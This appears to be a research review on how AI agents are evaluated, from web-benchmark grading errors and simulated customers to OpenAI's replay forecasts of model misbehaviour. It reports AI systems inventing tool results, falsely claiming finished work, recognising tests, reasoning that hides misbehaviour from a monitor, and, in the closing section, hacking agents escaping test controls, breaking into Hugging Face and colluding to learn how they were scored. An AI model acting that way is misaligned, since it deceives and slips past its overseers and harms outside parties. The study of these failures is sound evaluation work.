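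Comparing WebArena's copied sites with live ones shows how much the grader matters. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of human-reviewed agent runs. For an agent built on Claude 3.7, WebArena's grading rules gave a success rate of 30.8%, while the human reviewers gave 55.1%. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, people judged another agent built on Claude 3.7 successful on 56.3% of tasks. Almost all of the gap between WebArena's official score and the live score comes from the grading, so it doesn't show that the model did far better on the live web. The close match between the two human scores also proves little, because the agents' programs and the tasks were different.

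Live results for the same model can also differ. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 38.3% on Online-Mind2Web for Claude 3.7 when Browser Use controls it, 18 points below the result above. The program, the date and possibly the grading differ, and nobody can restore the websites to their earlier state to find out how much each difference contributed. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of freezing a site, which would require running one agent on a live site and on a fresh copy of it, with the same tasks and grader.

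### Errors in the grading

A frozen site makes grading errors easier to find, because a reviewer can inspect the same task again. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. They reset the sites before each evaluation, and people reviewed every run that the automatic grader had marked as failed. The agent could take up to 15 or 25 actions, and in some runs it also received written guidance on how to do such tasks.

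| Setup | Successes, automatic grader | Successes after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| 15 actions, with guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| 25 actions, with guidance | 51 | 63 |

The review added 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points to the success rates, typically by crediting correct answers in an unexpected format and changes to the site that the final check had missed. The grading errors also affected comparisons between setups. With ten more actions, the unguided agent had six fewer successes under the automatic grader, but only one fewer after the review.

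Gan and colleagues corrected only failures, so their scores still include any runs that the grader wrongly passed. In the AgentRewardBench data, human reviewers rejected about a fifth of the WebArena runs that the rules accepted. Grading errors also reversed the ranking of two agents. The GPT-4o agent scored 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3% when graded by reviewers, but 25.6% and 29.5% when graded by the rules.

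Some errors are in the tasks themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports correcting 71 tasks in a manual review, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders instead of 21. WebArena-Verified is a revised release that addresses such problems. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it as keeping the original setting but having audited tasks and answers, a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same run, and versioned data. A score on the verified release is therefore not directly comparable with an older WebArena score, even though the websites are the same.

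### A fixed library for search agents

Agents that research questions across the whole web cannot be tested on a full copy of it. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult questions with short answers, lets agents search the live web, so two agents may use different search engines and see different pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents.

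To build it, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported the answer. People checked these pages and looked for more where the evidence was incomplete. The researchers then added misleading documents from ordinary web searches, about 76 per question. They kept 830 questions and dropped the other 436, mostly because o3 found no evidence, a page could not be saved, or the evidence was incomplete.

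Because the library is fixed, the researchers could switch search tools and keep everything else the same. They used BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches meaning.

| Model | Correct answers with BM25 | Correct answers with the neural search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
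| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Every model improved with the better search tool, but by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of these six with BM25 and last with the neural tool. This is an example of the interaction between agent and conditions described at the start. A fair comparison with one search tool does not establish which model is better with another. On the live web, each company may use its own search engine, so results would reflect this effect as well as the quality of the model.

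The search tool can affect scores more than the model does. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to find them with BM25. Scores also depend on how much of each document the tool shows. In the main tests it showed only the opening, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

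The fixed library leaves out much of what makes live research difficult. Pages do not disappear, block the agent or change between visits, and every question has supporting evidence that someone managed to save. The library is also tiny compared with the web. To test whether this matters, the researchers enlarged it to about 9.8 million documents, almost 100 times its original size, and reran two models. With the neural tool, Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1 from 10.4% to 8.3%. With BM25, both improved slightly and their ranking reversed, by margins of less than one point. Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger library does not change the ranking of search tools or agents. That seems fair for the search tools, but two models that answer so few questions correctly provide little evidence about stronger ones.

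### Simulated customers and real ones

Many tests of service agents, including τ-bench, have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared these simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

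The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, reaching 77.8%, so a simulated test could overstate its performance by up to 14 percentage points. With the four models trained specifically to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions, not to greater realism.

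The simulated customers were also more alike than real ones and more cooperative. These are the figures for GPT-4o, as shares of the customer's messages:

| Type of message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer might open with her full name, email address, order number and order date, so the agent never has to work out what is missing. A real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. When something goes wrong, simulated customers also tend to suggest another way forward, whereas real people complain. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. These differences plausibly explain the higher success rate with simulated customers, but Zhou and colleagues did not vary them one at a time to measure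 how much each contributes.

On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

*Lost in Simulation* found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with people. It used 18 τ-bench shopping tasks in six groups, chosen so that GPT-4o as the agent succeeded in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of five attempts with a simulated customer, for an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, but the differences were larger in some groups. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated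 customers, and 39.0% of the time on the tasks where its success rate with them had been 60%.

Task selection may explain part of the first result. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>), so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. Selection does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, so that drop is better evidence that the simulated customers made the tasks too easy.

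The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though only 22 people in that age range spoke African American Vernacular English. Testing with a simulated customer who speaks in only one way would hide these differences, so a shop might release an agent that serves some customers much worse than others.

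Participants in both studies were playing a role, and real customers waiting for their own money may be more impatient or better informed about their orders. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic grading. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and judged 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some participants may have misjudged whether the agent changed the right record, but a shop that checks only the database would miss much of what its customers notice.

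### Checking a simulated user built from a recording

Testers can also build a simulated user from a real person's session. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this with sessions in which people and agents made things such as web apps and games. The replay keeps the person's first message and files, and a model writes the later messages, guided by a profile of the person's goal, requirements and manner.

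A simulated user's profile can reflect how the original agent behaved. If the person was annoyed because that agent made mistakes, the profile may describe her as always dissatisfied, and the simulated user will then criticise a new agent that does good work. The same error occurs when a driving test replays a driver's braking even though the car ahead has not cut in.

The researchers planted this fault and nine others in their simulated users, then tested whether existing methods for judging simulators gave the faulty users lower scores. Other faults included a changed goal, a user who stopped too early, and one who favoured a particular agent. Three existing methods each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favouritism. Users who accepted broken work even got higher combined scores than the unmodified ones. The researchers' own new measures detected all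 ten faults, but they had designed the faults too. They then used the new measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users.

### When the model already knows the outcome

If a model was trained after the date of a recording, its training data may include what happened next. Suppose a tester gives a forecasting agent web pages stored up to 1 March and asks whether the central bank will cut interest rates that month. If the model's training data runs to August, it may include the answer. Similarly, a trading agent tested on last year's share prices may have been trained on data showing which companies did well. Share prices are otherwise suitable for replay, since an agent that buys a few shares hardly affects them. Even a perfect recording would not prevent the leak,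 because the leaked information is in the model.

Remembered outcomes can raise an agent's score substantially. If an agent predicts 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly by reasoning alone, but remembers the outcome of 40% of the questions in the test, it will score 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%. Testing two versions of an agent on the same questions does not cancel the error, because the version with more recent training data remembers more of the answers.

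Tests on published tasks have a similar leak, because a model may have seen the tasks in training, and *Lost in Simulation* shows how hard the effect is to measure. When the researchers changed the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. They could not separate the effect of the newer model's greater ability from that of any exposure to τ-bench's tasks in training. The agent itself used GPT-4o, which was released a month before the benchmark.

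Testers can take the same precaution with forecasts and trades by using only events from after the model's training data ends. For a recent model, this may leave only a few months of events, in which a trading agent may see just one kind of market. Testers can also compare scores on events before and after that date. A sharp drop suggests that the model remembered the earlier outcomes, although the later events may be harder to predict. Hiding company names and dates makes recall harder, but it also removes information that a forecaster could use without remembering the outcome.

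Stored pages also need checking for information added after their publication date. An article dated February may contain a correction added in April or links to later headlines, so the tester needs a copy saved at the time. The surest way to keep out later information is to have the agent predict events that have not happened yet and wait for the results, but this is slow and means running the test live.

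### Site changes and what to disclose

Live tests include site changes but do not control them, while frozen tests leave them out. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) introduces changes in a controlled way. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. An older design may have its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one may show pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same, so a difference in score between versions comes from the design. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version.

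A test like this could show whether the shop's claims agent copes when the courier moves a button. But the tester still chooses the changes, and the courier may make one the tester didn't anticipate, such as requiring a photograph of the parcel. A frozen copy is better for comparing two versions of the agent, and a recent live trial is better for checking whether either can file claims today.

A reader can judge such results only if the report describes the environment. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to declare what they tested, under which conditions, and which other scores are comparable. For web and service agents, the description should include the dates of live runs, the version of any copied site, the search tool and its document collection, and the cutoff date of the model's training data. Evaluators should keep live and replayed results separate, as in the benchmarking suite by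 Zhong and colleagues.

The report should also count the tasks it left out, because they are rarely a random sample:

| Test | Tasks kept | Main reasons for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Verified, in *Web$hell* | 789 of 812 | Missing Wikipedia data |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 of 1,266 | Evidence not found, incomplete or impossible to save |
| Online-Mind2Web, in *SkillWeaver* | 57 of 300 | Cost, and sites the browser tool could not access |

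An agent that does well on the 57 tasks may fail on sites that block it, which its users will also want to visit. Evaluators also need to count blocked pages and outages during a run separately. Zhu and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot tell from a final score alone whether the model or the environment failed, so they need to log what the agent saw.

Evaluators who use simulated customers should name the model that played them and give its instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area with people as the customers. Evaluators should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

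## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

A replay can also serve as a forecast. The shop would run the new version of its agent on last month's conversations, record how often it misbehaves, release it, then count again among real customers. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used conversations with four GPT-5-series models to forecast how often three of them would misbehave. The study refines the list of misaligned behaviours from an earlier form of this work, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll described on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025.

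### From a stored conversation to a forecast

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is awaiting release. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and discard everything after each one. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each kind already on the list, GPT-5 Thinking follows a fixed instruction and marks whether each reply shows it. The share of marked replies is the forecast for that kind. The researchers freeze the forecasts and, after the release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4.

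The test is open-loop and stops after one reply, so it doesn't need a simulated user to answer the new model. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But GPT-5.2 wrote half of each conversation history and the users were responding to it, so the histories are not exogenous.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, the coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary text chats. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concern misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results.

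The same model marks the replies before and after release, so the forecasts are about how often that model flags a reply. A forecast could be accurate even if the model missed half of all harassment both times.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate is the same as for the previous model. The other uses hard prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already runs these prompts before each release, and they cover nine of the content categories.

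When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The others come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which the researchers made the forecasts retrospectively. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model had failed on any hard prompt about extremism, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

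Replay has an advantage when a set of hard prompts has become too easy to show a difference. But its forecasts for extremism are based on very few replies. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, so the predicted rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to about one extra reply.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5× for the forecast rates, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, and any method that accounts for this will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

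These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
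| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast *p* against the *K* flagged replies among *N* real ones:

$$\text{score}=-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

A lower score is better, and mistakes about common behaviours raise it more. Replay scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain. Its loss on fabricated facts cancelled its large gain on tool results, and the calculator behaviour added a further loss. Without the calculator category, replay's average would still have been marginally worse.

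Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in the categories that matter most, those whose rates changed by at least 1.5×. Its error was smaller in 8 of these 11 categories, and in only 3 of the other 9. But this comparison favours replay, because the alternative method assumes no change and so is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5× in those 11 categories. Before release, a team also cannot know which rates will change, only which forecasts differ from the current rate. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5×. Five of those rates then moved in the forecast direction and three moved the opposite way.

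Part of the problem is that this compares a simulated rate with a real one, so any error in the simulation looks like a change in the model. To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the study compared simulated rates for both models, which cancels errors that affect them equally. OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way.

### When the researchers fixed the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. Once they had seen the results, they found two mistakes in the comparison. They had miscalculated the estimates from hard prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both mistakes had made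 replay look better. The paper reports the tests at each stage:

| Forecasts | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, results not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Replay never showed a significant gain over unchanged rates. Its gain over hard prompts appears only in the forecasts that the researchers revised after release, and the paper says that the final value should not count as confirmation. The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage in this test because they do not measure rates directly, so the researchers had to convert their results with a line fitted to just three earlier models in each category. For example, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the hard prompts for non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

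### Why the worst forecast failed

In what the researchers call calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The real rate was 35.2, about three times GPT-5.2's rate and about 21 times the forecast.

An error like this can come from the conversation histories or from the test environment, meaning the software and tools that surround the model during the simulation. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write replies to histories from its own deployment, which they could do only after release. Let *F* be the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's histories, *S* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own histories, and *P* the real rate. Then

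$$\frac{F}{P}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{P}$$

*S* and *P* come from the same model and the same kind of histories, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the test environment. *F* and *S* come from the same model in the same environment, so a difference between them suggests an effect of the older histories. The total forecast error, *F*/*P*, combines both effects.

The two errors can partly cancel, so a poor simulation can still produce a fairly good forecast. Suppose a behaviour really occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies. If the test environment suppresses it, the simulation on current histories might give 5, a quarter of the true rate. If the older histories happen to provoke the behaviour twice as often as current ones, the forecast becomes 10, half the true rate.

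Older histories never caused an error of more than about 2.5× for GPT-5.4. Since the calculator forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, the test environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since corrected. The browser may also have contributed, because it depends on websites that change, and calculator hacking can happen only through the browser. The paper does not identify the cause of this particular error.

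This is encouraging for replay, because engineers can improve a test environment but cannot know in advance what users will ask. It also measures the harm done by histories that another model helped to write. But the limit of 2.5× comes from two neighbouring models that people used in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities, which people might use quite differently.

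The real rates also vary while a model is in use. The median variation in weekly rates within one model's deployment was greater than the median change between models. Only the largest changes were bigger between models. OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. Chance probably explains some too, because GPT-5.1's sample works out at about 50,000 conversations a week, which would contain only about three cases of self-harm content. The researchers had drawn their histories from a long period to get a broad sample, but now think the most recent weeks might give better forecasts.

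The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, found in retrospect, of a fairly common behaviour. The same method later underestimated how often the behaviour occurred by a factor of 21, so a replay can reveal a problem without accurately predicting how common it will be.

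### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this evaluation awareness has already affected alignment test results for current models. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model each complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

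| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The first measure shows how recognisable the material is, not whether the model was thinking about tests while it worked. The model usually recognised conventional tests by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

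The 26.8% figure combines 15 tests of deceptive behaviour, but nearly all of it comes from one large test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 43.7%. On eight of the others, the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. Conventional tests are therefore almost always recognisable, but models do not always mention it.

Models suspected a test slightly less in replay than in real use on all three measures. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a replay without simulated tools. If so, the lower figure is a sign that the replay left out some of what happens in real use.

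### Coding agents with simulated tools

Chat replies need few tools, but a coding agent may call hundreds in one task. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model use the real tools, because it might delete data or leak secrets, the kind of harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 wrote the new final turn, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

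The model that simulated the tools had four aids. It could read the original run, so it could repeat the original answer to an identical request or reproduce a temporary network failure. It could run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could search a database of past tool requests and responses to see what real ones look like. It could also read from network services, but not change anything on them.

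To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the final turn and asked which was real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose the simulated version 50% of the time.

A score near 50% shows that this judge could not tell the versions apart, but the simulation may still predict misbehaviour incorrectly. For example, the shop's simulated payment service might never reject a refund. Most real refunds go through, so each simulated run would look normal to the judge. But the test would never show what the agent does after a rejection, which may be when it breaks the rules.

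Serious misbehaviour is also too rare to affect the realism score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives a rate of 0.01% for actions that a user would strongly object to. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 such actions, and the simulator could get all 12 wrong without visibly changing the score. The simulator also has less information to draw on when the new model departs from the original run, which may be when a new kind of misbehaviour appears.

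Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates matched those in the original runs "just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI. This tests the simulation on a model that tends to repeat its own earlier steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) comes closest to checking a forecast for a new model. The replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the company says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. It does not give the figures. Some of the replayed histories also came from internal use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not fixed before that use began.

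Later results also show that low evaluation awareness in chats does not carry over to every replay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work by several models. A judge chose Astra's simulated run over the real one 42.6% of the time, down from the 49.5% reported earlier, but the judge was a newer model and may have been better at spotting differences.

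In the same replay, the monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for seriously objectionable actions. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model showed awareness of being tested. However, the monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal incriminating information. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

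### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. This is good enough for a rough comparison but not for deciding between two similar models. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant.

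Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. In six categories connected with agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, they report errors about 37 times those in the other categories. They also report an average error of 3.6× across all the misalignment categories, most of which are agentic, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. The ratio of 37 is better read as a sign of serious failure than as a precise measurement. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, so they offer few chances to observe an agent at work.

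Sheahan and Carroll also compared this replay with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the replay, they had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models tested both ways, the two methods agreed on which model in a pair was better in 53 of 55 cases.

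This close agreement is surprising because one method uses ordinary chats and the other uses artificial provocations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. They can't tell which explanation is right. They took the Petri scores from a published chart and inferred some of the models' names from release dates. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

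### Checks after later releases

OpenAI built the models, made the forecasts, supplied the grader and measured the results. Registering the forecasts limited how far the researchers could adjust them afterwards, and they published corrections that weakened their case. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main comparison without its private data. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a press report on the study, cites no independent replication.

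In April 2026, OpenAI published its next round of forecasts, for GPT-5.5, and called the method "still experimental". By July it had changed the simulation so much that, according to OpenAI, it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates, so they did not provide a second test. In April, OpenAI had forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment.

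OpenAI forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. To check the new simulation, it also ran GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversation histories. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be chance. This check tests only the simulated environment. To test the new forecasts fully, OpenAI would need to apply the same measurements to GPT-5.6 Sol's real conversations, and it has said that making such checks possible is a priority.

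## Rare events and incidents: the variation that replay can lose

OpenAI replayed hundreds of thousands of conversations, and the rarest kinds of misbehaviour still appeared only a few times. A shop replaying a few dozen recorded refunds would probably never see them. Rarity is one of four reasons a recording can lack something that matters after release.

### What a recording can leave out

Some events are so rare that no recording contains them. If the payment service charges a customer twice in one refund out of 10,000, a library of 50 recorded refunds has a 99.5% chance of containing no such case (0.9999<sup>50</sup>). Test equipment can make this worse, as happened when the emulator settings suppressed nearly all packet losses.

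Other conditions arise only because of what the new agent does. Suppose the old version paid each refund in one transfer, but the new version splits it into two. The payment service's fraud filter then blocks the second transfer. Recording more of the old version's refunds would not capture this block, because the old version never triggers it.

People and opponents also adapt. A reactive car or a simulated customer can respond within a single run, but people learn from one encounter to the next. If the new version stops asking for photographs whenever a customer threatens to complain, someone will notice and post the trick on a forum. A month later, many customers may be threatening to complain, but the recordings only show how customers behaved before the trick existed.

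The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, a new law may extend the return period. A test on last month's refunds would then mark an outdated answer as correct.

### How much an uneventful test proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and a tester sees no failure in *N* independent runs. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

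$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The tester needs about 30,000 such runs to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

Replaying one recording 1,000 times samples the agent's randomness 1,000 times but the conditions only once. If no replay fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent fails on that particular refund less than 0.3% of the time. For other refunds, the replays count as a single sample, and the exact formula puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 95%.

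Now suppose the shop replays 50 recordings 20 times each and sees no failure in 1,000 runs. How much this proves depends on how strongly runs of the same recording resemble each other. If ρ is the correlation between two such runs, the effective number of runs is roughly 1,000/(1 + 19ρ):

| Correlation between runs of one recording | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
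| 0 (only the agent's randomness matters) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.35 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (only the conditions matter) | 50 | 6% |

For a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, the bounds range from 30 to 600 failures a month. A test without failures provides no data for estimating the correlation ρ, so the cautious bound is 6%. Running 1,000 different recordings once each would give a bound of 0.3% whatever ρ is, as long as the recordings are independent, which they are not if 40 of them come from the afternoon of a single outage.

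The bound applies only to conditions like those the shop recorded. It does not cover situations the new version creates, customers who have adapted, or next year's rules. OpenAI added a similar warning to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra a few days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Tests that reached real systems

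In 2026, agents under test at several organisations acted on real systems that had nothing to do with the test. All of these tests measured hacking ability, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describe three different kinds of connection:

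| Test | Connection to the internet | What the agents had been told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | No direct access, but a shared internal service had some | To exploit a given weakness in a piece of software |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Open by mistake | That they had no internet access |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | Which simulated networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet |

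According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents got past the controls on the shared service on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. METR, a research organisation, sent staff to examine the records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

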